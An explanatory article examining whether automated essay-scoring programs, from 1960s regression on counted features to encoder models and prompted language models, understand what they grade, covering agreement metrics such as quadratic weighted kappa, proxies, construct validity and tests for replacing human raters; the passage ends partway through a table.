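# Do language models that score essays understand what they read?

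## How do programs score essays, and what could "understanding" mean here?

Automated essay scoring is the grading of essays by computer, whether the program counts commas or runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers built the first such programs in the 1960s, a large testing organization has used one since 1999, and anyone can now get a score and a paragraph of comments from a chatbot. People have asked from the start whether these programs understand what they grade. The answer depends partly on how the programs work and partly on what "understand" means.

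### The task

Much of the research uses essays from a competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. The collection holds 12,978 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, answering eight questions. One question presents two opinions on whether computers benefit society and asks students to take a side and persuade readers in a letter to a local newspaper. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reprints this question with its rubric, the written criteria for each score from 1 to 6. A letter with no more than very minimal support gets a 1. A 4 requires a position with adequate support and satisfactory organization. A 6 requires a clear and thoughtful position, persuasive support and sophisticated transitions.

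Two human raters marked each of the 1,783 letters against this rubric. Each rater gave a holistic score, which is one mark for the whole essay. Another question in the collection asks for a story about patience. Those stories have trait scores instead, which are separate marks for ideas, organization, style and conventions such as spelling.

The raters often differ. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari, 2021) reports that they gave the same mark to about 65% of the computer letters. The organizers therefore combined each pair of marks into one "resolved" score. For the computer letters, they added the two marks, which gives a scale from 2 to 12. For four of the other seven questions, they took the higher mark whenever the raters disagreed. An automated grader receives the essay and must produce a number close to what the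 raters gave.

### Regression on counted features

Project Essay Grade, the first of these programs, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Ellis Page, who led the project, described the procedure in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high-school essays. The team then guessed which countable features might correlate with those judgments and wrote routines to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer turned each essay into thirty numbers, including its length in words, its average word length, the number of commas, apostrophes and spelling errors, and whether it had a title.

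The last step was multiple regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which a sum of measurements comes closest to a known quantity, here the teachers' judgments:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

Each $x$ is one of the counts, and each $b$ is its weight. Once the weights are fixed, the program can score an essay that no teacher has seen. None of the thirty numbers measures what a sentence asserts, and Page acknowledged that his programs had "largely ignored order and sequence". Rearranging the sentences within every paragraph would leave all thirty numbers unchanged.

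Later programs kept the arithmetic and chose better things to count. The best documented is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization behind the GRE and TOEFL examinations. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, described a version with ten features:

- Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program counts the errors of each type, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm.
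- Two concern structure. A separate program, which learned from essays that people had annotated by hand, labels stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. The organization feature measures how far the result falls short of a five-paragraph essay with three supported points. The development feature is the average length of the labelled pieces.
- Two describe the words themselves: how rare they are and how long.
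- Two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays already scored by people. One records which score group the essay most resembles in its choice of words, the other how closely it resembles the top group.

The program puts the ten values on a common scale, takes their weighted average and rescales the result so that its scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's. The two vocabulary comparisons, the only features tied to the topic, carried 15% of the weight on average.

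The organization feature is much closer to the rubric than a count of apostrophes, because human raters do care whether an essay has a thesis and supports it. But the feature depends on which pieces are present, so a bad reason in the right place counts as much as a good one. The developers were open about the limits. Attali and Burstein wrote that such systems "do not actually read and understand essays as humans do", and ETS tells customers in *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* that the program "doesn't have the ability to read". In high-stakes tests, ETS combines e-rater's scores with human ratings. In *How the e-rater Engine Works*, ETS recommends the program for tasks scored on the quality of the writing rather than on whether the claims are correct.

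### Encoder models

In the late 2010s, researchers began to let the program learn its own features. One kind of program that does this is an encoder model, a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, called vectors. The best known is BERT. Developers first train an encoder model on a large body of ordinary text, for instance by hiding words and having it predict them. Essay-scoring researchers then train it further on essays with human scores.

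To score an essay, the program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that also encodes its position. In each of a dozen or so "attention" layers, the model recomputes every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so the vector for "they" can come to depend on a noun two sentences earlier. In the simplest design, the vector at the first position serves as a summary of the whole essay, and a final layer converts it into a single number between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate design, with one encoder for sentences and another for the full text, but it ends the same way. The program then converts the number to the rubric's scale and rounds it. On a scale from 1 to 6, an output of 0.58 becomes 3.9, and the essay gets a 4.

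During training, the model scores an essay that a human has already scored. The training program squares the difference between the two scores, then slightly adjusts the model's internal weights in the direction that would have reduced it. Choi and colleagues do this with about 1,000 scored essays for most questions. The model receives only the essays and their scores, not the rubric, and it will use any pattern in the essays that helps predict the scores, whether or not that pattern is in the rubric.

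An encoder model takes word order into account, so it could in principle respond to how one claim bears on another, which a count of commas cannot do. It is hard to tell from the outside whether it does, because nobody chose its features and no list of them exists. Standard BERT models also accept only about 512 tokens. Essays on one of the eight competition questions average 650 words, so a grader that runs such a model only once per essay never processes the end of a typical essay on that question.

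### Prompted language models

A general model such as GPT needs no scored essays. The user writes an instruction, and the model continues the text. Mathew and colleagues told the model that it was an essay-grading assistant and gave it the permitted range of scores, the essay question, the full rubric and the student's essay. They asked for a score followed by an explanation that refers to the rubric. In one variant, they added two sample essays with the scores people had given them.

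The model then produces a score the same way it writes anything else. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The score is one of those tokens, and it comes out as a "4" because training on enormous quantities of text, and on people's judgments of the model's earlier answers, made "4" likely to follow the rubric and this essay. Neither the rubric's authors nor the model's developers specified a formula that links the essay to the number.

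Such a grader is given the rubric and can write a rationale, the reasons for its score, which makes it look far more like a human rater than e-rater does. But if the score comes before the rationale, the rationale cannot have helped to produce it, unless the model worked through the essay in a separate reasoning stage before it answered. Mathew and colleagues tested GPT and Llama models up to GPT-5 mini and found that their scores agreed only weakly with people's.

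### How researchers measure agreement

Most researchers judge a grader by its agreement with human scores, as Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (2023), observe. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; negative values are possible. Large disagreements count for much more than small ones. The formula, which Choi and colleagues write out in full, comes down to one fraction:

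$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \left(\frac{i-j}{N-1}\right)^2$$

If the human gives an essay a score of $i$ and the program gives it $j$, the essay gets the penalty on the right, which grows with the square of the gap between the scores. $N$ is the number of possible scores. $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the sum of the penalties over all the essays, and $D_{\text{expected}}$ is the sum expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. In that case, the number of essays with the pair $i$ and $j$ would be the number the human scored $i$, times the number the program scored $j$, divided by the total number of essays.

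Take ten invented essays on a scale from 1 to 6, one human rater and three programs.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Exact matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Program A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Program B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Program C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.00 |

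Program A's scores are off by one point on four essays. Each miss adds 1/25 to the top of the fraction, for a total of 4/25, or 0.16. To get the bottom, we pair each of the ten human scores with each of the ten program scores, square the hundred differences, add them up and divide by ten. That gives 18, and dividing by 25 gives 0.72. Kappa is 1 − 0.16/0.72, or about 0.78.

Program B matches the human on nine essays out of ten but gives a 5 to an essay the human gave a 2. That miss adds a penalty of 9/25, more than all of A's errors together, and brings kappa down to 0.57. Program C gives every essay a 4. It is within one point of the human on eight essays out of ten, but its kappa is zero.

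For comparison, the two human raters reached 0.72 on the computer letters. Ormerod and colleagues' table shows this figure ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 across the eight competition questions.

The expected disagreement, on the bottom of kappa's fraction, grows with the spread of the scores, so the same mistakes give a lower kappa on a batch of similar essays than on a varied one. If the expected disagreement in the example were half as large, A's four small errors would give a kappa of 0.56 instead of 0.78. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) shows that kappa can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of scores in it and the length of the scale. A kappa from one set of essays is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will do on another.

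### Proxies and construct validity

Kappa measures how closely two sets of scores match, but we can't tell from it why they match. The field has two older ideas that address that question.

Page distinguished the qualities a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words, from the features a computer can measure that tend to accompany them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He called the qualities "trins", for intrinsic, and the measurable features "proxes", for approximations. The modern word for a prox is "proxy". Writers who choose words well tend to use rarer ones, but a student can also fill an essay with rare words and use them badly.

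The other idea, construct validity, comes from educational testing. A score has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the skill the test is meant to measure, which testers call the construct. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, explain that the developers of a scoring program for a standardized test often have to argue for this separately from showing that the program agrees with human raters. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that measured only an essay's length could agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other, yet nobody would call it a valid test of writing.

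It isn't obvious what an essay score measures. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and two colleagues asked 53 readers, including academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, to sort student essays by merit, without defining merit. The readers fell into five groups. One put ideas first, and the others put form, flavor, mechanics or wording first. Modern rubrics grew out of findings like these and combine all five qualities. A program can check some of what they reward quite directly, such as spelling. It can learn to recognize other qualities, such as good organization, from examples that people have annotated. For some others, developers have only proxies. Much of a program's agreement with human graders might therefore come from the parts of the rubric that don't require understanding the argument.

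### Four senses of "understands the essay"

*Scoring it as a competent reader would.* In the weakest sense, a grader understands an essay if it gives the score a competent person would. Page called this goal "rating simulation", which means reproducing the human judgment without much concern for how it comes about. Experiments can fully test this sense by comparing scores. The choice of essays matters a great deal, because a grader may match people on a thousand ordinary letters but differ from them on a strange one, while a competent reader can handle both.

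In a richer sense, understanding an essay means tracking its claims. The grader must recognize what the essay asserts and how the assertions relate, including which one is the thesis and which sentences support or undercut it. In 1967, Page imagined a "hypothetical complete essay grader" that would parse each sentence, work out what the pronouns referred to, break the text into elementary propositions and record the relations among them, including cause and subordination. A reader who tracks claims will notice if a student argues for two paragraphs that computers bring families together and then, without signaling the change, argues that they drive families apart.

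Experiments can also test for this sense of understanding, though less directly. Researchers mainly use controlled edits, in which they change one property of an essay, keep the rest as fixed as possible and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the grader may have failed to detect the change, or detected it and given it no weight. Researchers can help tell these explanations apart by asking a language model about the essay or examining the model's internal workings.

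"Understanding" could mean having internal states that are about the essay's subject. When a person reads the letter about computers and families, something in their mind is about computers and families too. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and they disagree about what gives something this property. Researchers can look for patterns inside a model that go with particular subjects, alter those patterns, and see how the output changes. This work can show that a pattern carries information about computers and that the model uses it. Deciding whether the pattern is also *about* computers requires a theory of intentionality, which the experiments don't provide.

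Understanding an essay could also mean grasping it consciously, as someone the writer addresses. The student wrote to change the minds of a newspaper's readers, and a human reader can feel drawn to an argument or resent it. Attali and Burstein describe what Page and a colleague, Nancy Petersen, had called the "humanistic objection", that a computer's judgments should be rejected out of hand because it will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does. Attali and Burstein thought this might be the hardest objection to answer. Experiments on scores can't test for this kind of understanding, since a grader with conscious experience and one without could give the same score and comments.

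People, like programs, can understand a text in one sense without understanding it in another. Two teachers may both follow every claim in a letter and feel addressed by it, yet give it a 3 and a 5 because one of them cares more about spelling.

Two positions recur in the debate over automated grading. According to the agreement view, a program does its job if it gives the scores that competent human raters would give, however it arrives at them. Critics who raise the comprehension objection say that a program that doesn't understand the content isn't grading writing, even if its scores match the raters'. Some of these critics would accept a program that could follow an essay's argument, while others would accept only a human reader.

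## Why might agreement with human raters be enough?

Ellis Page taught high-school English before he turned to computers. In a chapter of Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), he recalled that one assignment could leave a teacher with 150 papers to mark. He built his program to take over some of that work, and he made the first sustained case for the agreement view while defending it.

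In its strongest form, the argument is that a testing organization hires another rater to get the score competent raters would give. If a program gives that score faster and more cheaply, on essays not used to build it, it has done the rater's job. On this view, what happens inside the program matters no more than the private thoughts of a rater whose scores nobody disputes.

### Simulating the rating

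Page divided the field into a grid, with content and style as the columns and rating simulation and master analysis as the rows. Rating simulation aims only to match the human score, while master analysis aims to give an accurate and deep account of the essay itself. If the second reason in a letter about computers contradicts the first, a master analysis has to find the contradiction. A simulation only has to output the score that raters would give, such as a 3, whether or not anything in the program corresponds to the contradiction. Page started with the simulation of style ratings, though he warned that neither the rows nor the columns were mutually exclusive.

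A master analysis would measure Page's trins directly, while a simulation needs only proxes. Correlation measures how closely a prox follows a trin. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they fit a perfect straight line but one falls as the other rises.

Among Page's thirty counts, the best predictor of the teachers' judgments was variation in word length, with a correlation of .53. Next came average word length, at .51, and the number of words that appeared on a list of common words, at −.48. The number of commas correlated at .34, spelling errors at −.21, and having a title at only .04. Teachers don't set out to reward varied word length, so it presumably predicts the grade because writers with large vocabularies mix long words with short ones.

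In the regression, the count of common words got almost no weight, probably because word length carried much of the same information. The multiple correlation, which is the correlation between the weighted sum and the teachers' judgments, was .71. Squaring it shows that the counts accounted for about half of the variation in the judgments. Page repeated the analysis on essays the same students had written about a month apart from the first set and got .71 again.

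A regression with thirty predictors also fits chance patterns in the essays used to build it, so its multiple correlation overstates how well it would predict scores for other essays. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that Page had given a more cautious figure of .65 in a 1966 article, after adjustment, for 276 essays and 32 features. A better check is to score essays that were not used to build the regression.

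### "Which one is the Computer?"

For that check, Page used the weights from one group of 138 essays to score 138 essays by other students. Four people had judged the same essays. He then printed the correlations between all five judges, labeled only by letter, under the title "Which one is the Computer?" Each pair of judges appears once below.

| Judge | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | .51 | | | |
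| C | .51 | .53 | | |
| D | .44 | .56 | .48 | |
| E | .57 | .61 | .49 | .59 |

Judge C is the computer. Its correlations with the four human judges range from .48 to .53, while the humans' correlations with one another range from .44 (A and D) to .61. Page concluded that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell the five judges apart.

In *Automated Essay Scoring*, Page compared the result to the test for machine intelligence proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Just as the questioner sees only what the two write, a reader of Page's table sees only how the five judges' scores relate. Anyone who believes that C, the computer, isn't really grading must either find the difference in the scores or explain why a difference that never appears in them should matter.

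However, the table is an easier test than Turing's. Turing's questioner can choose the questions and follow up on a suspicious answer, while Page's reader sees a summary of how five judges scored ordinary schoolwork. Correlation also doesn't measure severity, so if one judge marked every essay two points lower than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

The teachers' disagreement with one another also makes the program harder to tell apart from them. Suppose each teacher's score is a judgment that all the teachers share plus a personal error, and that each person's errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The six correlations between teachers average .55, so a typical teacher's scores would correlate with the shared judgment at √.55, or .74. The program's correlations with the teachers average .50, so its scores would correlate with the shared judgment at about .50/.74, or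 .68. The program would then be slightly worse than a typical teacher, but the difference is hard to see in a table of only ten correlations. The result is still remarkable for a program that, as Page admitted, largely ignored word order.

In *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, Page and Petersen (1995) reported a blind test of the program on essays from an examination for future teachers, which the education journalist Debra Viadero also described (*Making the Grade*, 1995). ETS supplied 1,014 scored essays for tuning the program and 300 more for testing it. Six people had judged each test essay, and ETS withheld their scores from the researchers until the end. The program's scores correlated with the average of the six at about .88 and predicted that average better than pools of two or three judges did. The psychologist Timothy Keith used the same data to estimate each essay's "true"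 score and found that the program came slightly closer to it than individual judges did.

A program can score essays better than the people it imitates because it learns from many of their scores at once. Individual preferences, such as one rater's dislike of contractions and another's fondness for quotations, tend to cancel out, which brings the program's scores closer to the standards the raters share.

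### Why settle for the rating?

Page didn't try to copy how raters judge essays because nobody could describe the process well enough to program it. In the 1966 article, which Beigman Klebanov and Madnani quote at length, he wrote that people will readily explain how they judge essays, but that "the fuzziness and inutility of their thinking" becomes obvious as soon as someone tries to turn it into a computer program. The score they give, however, is a number that anyone can check. Rubrics have since made the criteria more explicit, but they don't remove the problem. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note that for some items, it remains unclear how to write reliable guidelines even for people who are asked to label that quality in an essay.

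Another argument is that human raters are themselves unreliable. According to Page and Petersen, two judges' scores in a large testing program typically correlate at only .50 or .60. Students are inconsistent too. In Page's data, the lengths of two essays written by the same student a month apart correlated at just .55. A score is therefore an unreliable judge's rough estimate from a single sample of the student's work. A program that replaces one such judge need not be perfect, and if it is more consistent than the judge, students may get fairer scores.

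Page also argued that scoring an essay requires much less than reading it. He compared it with machine translation, which had disappointed its backers after fifteen years of work. A translator has to carry every nuance of the original into the new text, while a grader only has to produce a number and can get it right while ignoring much of the essay. This explains how a program could succeed without using word order, which Page called crucial to a human reader. But if scoring requires only part of the ability to read, accurate scoring is evidence of only that part.

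Critics told Page that a computer might manage mechanics but would fail at creativity. In 1966, he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight independent ratings of each trait for every essay. The teachers agreed least about creativity. Their pooled ratings had a reliability of .72, compared with .85 for mechanics, where 1 would mean no random error. The thirty counts had a correlation of .66 with the creativity ratings, after an adjustment for the number of predictors. Page then corrected for the unreliability of the ratings by dividing by the square root of their reliability, which gave .66/√.72, or .78. The corrected figures were .78 for ideas and .77 for style, but only .69 for mechanics and .64 for organization.

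So the program did better on creativity than on mechanics, and Page blamed its apparent difficulty with creativity on the human ratings. But none of the program's thirty counts measures ideas or their originality. In his 2003 chapter, Page observed that ratings of different traits tend to correlate highly, because many judges give much the same overall opinion under each heading. A program could then predict the score for ideas by predicting the judge's general impression. The result shows that the program could match the scores teachers gave for ideas, but it is much weaker evidence that the program could match their assessment of the ideas themselves.

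### The objectors and Page's replies

In the same chapter, Page sorted his critics' objections into humanist, defensive and construct objections.

The humanists held that a program without understanding can't measure what a human judge measures. Page replied with a new version of Turing's game. Six human raters sit behind six doors, and the program is behind a seventh. We slide 300 essays under every door and get back only scores. Page said we could easily identify the program, because it would agree best with the other judges. Strictly speaking, the program would then lose Turing's game, but Page's point was that it would be the better rater.

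Agreement with human raters is a good answer to humanists who expect a lack of understanding to produce bad scores, but it doesn't answer the objection that students deserve a reader regardless of the scores. Philosophers also dispute whether passing such a test could ever establish understanding.

The defensive objection concerns students who write in bad faith. Page acknowledged that his test essays came from people who wanted good scores. Nicolas Wright, a student who tried to fool the program, told Viadero that he got a high score for a grammatical but nonsensical essay. It argued that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks, and sharks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. Page's answer was to flag odd essays for a person to check, using routines such as one that looked for common vulgarities. He conceded that nobody had shown that the program could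 catch bad-faith essays comprehensively, but pointed out that most high-stakes tests also had a person read each essay. This matters for the agreement view because a high correlation with human raters on sincere essays is little evidence of how the program will score insincere ones.

The construct objection was that the program counted the wrong things, proxes instead of trins, however well its scores correlated with people's. Page responded by asking how we know that a human judge is qualified. Testing programs drop the judges whose scores correlate poorly with everyone else's. One of those might have been the only good judge, but no one would find out, because correlation is the standard way to measure a judge's accuracy. Page argued that a measure we accept for people is also good enough for a program.

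This is the strongest argument for the agreement view, but its premise is also the most questionable. Correlation is only part of how testing programs choose raters. They first recruit people who can already read, often teachers, and then use correlation to find out which of them apply the standard consistently. The correlation therefore adds to a great deal of other evidence about what a human rater can do with a text, whereas it was nearly all the evidence there was for Page's program. A defender can reply that the other evidence is irrelevant if we only want the scores. Whether the scores alone are enough depends on what people use them for, and on whether the agreement would hold for essays unlike those in the test.

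### A modern test for replacing a rater

A high correlation with human scores doesn't settle whether a program may replace a human rater, because there is no agreed threshold for how high it must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. They designed it for language models that label or rate data in place of people, and it applies naturally to essays. The procedure requires at least three human raters, and they recommend using 50 to 100 items.

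The procedure leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the program's scores or that person's are closer to the remaining raters' scores. Here are five invented essays scored from 1 to 6, with rater 3 left out. The distance is the root mean square difference from raters 1 and 2, which is the square root of the average of the two squared differences.

| Essay | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Program | Rater 3's distance | Program's distance | Closer |
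|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Program |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Program |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Rater 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |

Ties count for both the program and rater 3. The program is at least as close as rater 3 on four of the five essays, so its share, $\rho^f$, is 0.8. Rater 3 is at least as close as the program on three, so $\rho^h$ is 0.6.

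Five essays could easily produce such a difference by luck, so the next step is a significance test:

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of essays and $s$ is the standard deviation of the essay-by-essay results, which count as −1 when the program is closer, +1 when the rater is closer and 0 for a tie. The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for people costing more than programs. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2, a program can pass even if it does slightly worse than the person it would replace.

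Suppose the same pattern held for 50 essays, with the program closer on 20, rater 3 closer on 10, and 20 ties. Then $s$ is about 0.76 and $t$ is (−0.2 − 0.2)/0.107, or about −3.7, which is very unlikely to be luck, so the program beats rater 3. Without the allowance, $t$ would be only −1.9, which is not enough for a win once the procedure corrects for testing three raters. The procedure then repeats the comparison with rater 1 left out, and again with rater 2 left out. The program passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

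Calderon and colleagues also proved that, for numerical scores, the best grader would be one that gives each essay the average of its human scores. Page designed his program to match that average.

The test covered six language models and ten datasets, none of which contained student essays. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of instruction. In the dataset closest to essay grading, three experts had rated machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. All six models failed when the prompt contained only instructions, but two passed on smaller samples when it also included four scored examples.

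This test needs raters who have each scored many of the same items, but large testing programs often spread essays over many raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It repeatedly takes a random sample of items, draws three human scores for each, replaces one with the model's score and checks whether the panel still agrees about as well as before. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset passed. All eleven models tested on a persuasion dataset failed, which is discouraging for the automated grading of persuasive letters. Neither version of the test could use the prize competition's letters about computers, because each letter has only two independent scores.

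Omar and colleagues also describe a rival procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, which a program passes only if the panel's agreement stays roughly the same after the swap. A program that raised the agreement would fail, just as Page's program would be identifiable behind the seventh door. Omar and colleagues consider this the wrong standard for replacing raters, because greater reliability is a reason to replace them.

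Both newer tests have the same weakness as Page's table, because they compare a program with whichever people happen to be in the pool. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could get a program to pass by choosing weak raters. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a program that answered at random could pass when the human raters barely agreed with each other. They therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is clearly above chance, and they stress that it evaluates whether a program can replace a human rater, not whether the human scores contain a useful signal.

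### Scoring without reading

Defenders of the agreement view don't have to claim that the program reads, and they generally haven't. Viadero wrote in 1995 that Page's software could not read an essay the way an English teacher would. McAllister and White wrote in *Interested Complicities* (2006) that almost all developers of such systems acknowledge that their computers don't really understand the texts. Page still wanted a deeper analysis of essays for uses that a score couldn't serve, such as writing suitable comments for the student. He expected that writing these comments would sometimes be difficult for any foreseeable system.

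## How can a grader agree with human raters and miss the meaning?

Page's program agreed with teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with one another, though it had almost no information about what the essays asserted. One reason this can happen is that essays with more of what a program can count, such as words, also tend to have more of the qualities that raters reward. Another is that kappa and correlation summarize agreement over a whole batch of essays. Students write nearly all of those essays in earnest, so a program can give absurd scores to a rare kind of essay without changing either statistic much.

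### Length

Because word count alone can nearly match human agreement, Attali and Burstein thought agreement on single essays was not enough to validate a program. They preferred to check whether e-rater's score for one essay correlates with human scores for the same student's essay on another topic. After correcting for unreliability, they estimated that this correlation was nearly perfect. This is better evidence that e-rater measures something lasting about the student. But how much a student typically writes is also partly lasting, as Page's pairs of essays showed.

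Length predicts essay scores better on tests that give students less time to write. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman compared data from his own writing tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, several College Board reports and a study by Milo Beckman. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman also cites a study of untimed psychology essays in which the figure was 1.7%.

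He argues that students with little time and an unfamiliar topic differ mainly in how much they manage to write. The comparison doesn't isolate time, because the tests also differed in their students and topics. The psychology essays had a limit of 1,250 words, and length can't predict much if everyone writes up to the limit. Still, the figures show that a program's agreement with human raters can depend heavily on the test conditions, since a grader that relied on length would do well on 25-minute essays and badly on coursework.

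E-rater's developers tried to keep length out of its features. But according to Perelman, two ETS researchers found in 2008 that the organization and development features correlated so closely with word count that length could replace both.

### A grader with three features

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring*, tested how far a few surface features can go. (This is a different team from the one behind the two-encoder grader.) Their method, EASY, uses only an essay's length, the size of its vocabulary and the quality of its grammar. It learns from no scored essays. The formula is:

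$$\text{score} = \ln(1+n_e)\,\ln(1+n_v)\,\bigl(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,G\bigr)$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of words and $n_v$ the number of different words. The logarithms make each extra word count for less as the essay grows. A language model corrects each sentence, and the program calculates the share of words changed. A sentence with 4% of its words changed scores 0.96, and one with 10% or more changed scores 0. The grammar score $G$ is the average over all sentences. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much grammar matters, and the researchers chose its values with advice from the chatbot Claude.

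An essay with 300 words, 150 of them different, a grammar score of 0.8 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gets a raw score of 25.77. If the student reverses the thesis by inserting "not", which appears nowhere else in the essay, the raw score rises to 25.82 because the essay now has one more word.

The table compares EASY's kappas for the overall score with those of other systems in the same study. The first set of essays comes from the prize competition, the second from the TOEFL (a test of English for non-native speakers), and the third from school students learning English. Llama 3.1 is a general language model, and the study used a small version with 8 billion parameters.

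| Method | Human scores used in training | Competition | TOEFL | English learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | None | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, scoring one essay at a time | None | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing essays in pairs | None | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Encoder model trained on Llama's comparisons | None | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Best system trained on human scores | 4,000 to 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

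EASY beats the small language model's direct scoring on all three sets, even though only the model had a rubric. It trails the best trained systems by 0.15 to 0.23, but kappa can't show whether those systems gain their advantage by following what the essays argue or by using better proxies.

A program can match people's judgments of relevance without comparing the essay with the question. EASY's kappa for "prompt adherence", or how well an essay sticks to the question, was 0.61, although EASY never receives the question. An essay on the wrong subject would lose nothing if it was long, varied and grammatical. Students who write long and varied answers evidently tend to stay on topic as well, and raters may let their general impression of an essay affect their score for every trait, as Page suspected. EASY's kappa was 0.59 for content and 0.50 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation,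 but the averages for the three traits cover different groups of questions, so the gaps between them may not mean much.

### The dispute over the prize competition

In April 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays*, which compared nine vendors' programs with human raters on the competition's eight questions. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and news reports announced that machines graded as well as people. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) argues that their data do not support the claim and urges them to consider retracting the paper.

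His main objection is that the study measured people and programs differently. It compared each human rater with the other rater, but each program with the resolved score, which on four questions was the higher of the two raters' marks. Suppose an essay deserves a 3.4, but raters must give whole numbers. Two careful raters might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. The resolved score is 4 in three of those four cases. A program trained on resolved scores can learn to round up, but rounding up gives raters no advantage when they are compared with each other.

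The second rater and the programs were measured against the same score on only one question, because its resolved score was the first rater's mark. That question had one mark for ideas and organization and another for language conventions. On ideas and organization, the second rater's kappa was 0.80 and the best program's was 0.74. The second rater also beat all nine programs on conventions.

Perelman's tables show mixed results across all nine sets of scores in the competition. The median program had a higher kappa than the human raters on five sets and a lower one on four. On exact matches, the raters beat even the best program on six. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the programs equaled people, especially since the study reported no tests of statistical significance. But the median program's kappa was never more than about 0.10 below the raters', so the results still support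 a weaker claim of broad similarity.

Four of the eight questions tested whether students had understood a passage. One asked what obstacles builders faced in trying to let airships dock at the Empire State Building. The scoring notes listed the answers, including flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman was fairly confident that he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key phrases and their synonyms. He didn't build it, but the idea is plausible, because an answer that mentions flammable gases and air currents has probably earned credit for them, whatever its sentences say. The median program reached 0.76 on that question, against 0.74 for the two raters. So a grader may be able to match human raters on a comprehension question without understanding the passage or the answers.

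High agreement can also come from the way people score. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, argues that computers match human raters because testing programs train the raters to score like computers. It gives the example of raters being told not to judge whether information is accurate. The statement doesn't measure how much this training affects agreement. But if raters ignore false claims, a program's inability to recognize them doesn't lower its agreement with the raters.

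### What five nonsense essays do to kappa

Suppose Program A, from the ten-essay example of kappa, scores 1,000 ordinary essays with the same pattern of small errors. We then add five nonsense essays. The human rater gives each a 1, and the program gives each a 6.

| | 1,000 ordinary essays | With five nonsense essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Observed penalties | 16.0 | 21.0 |
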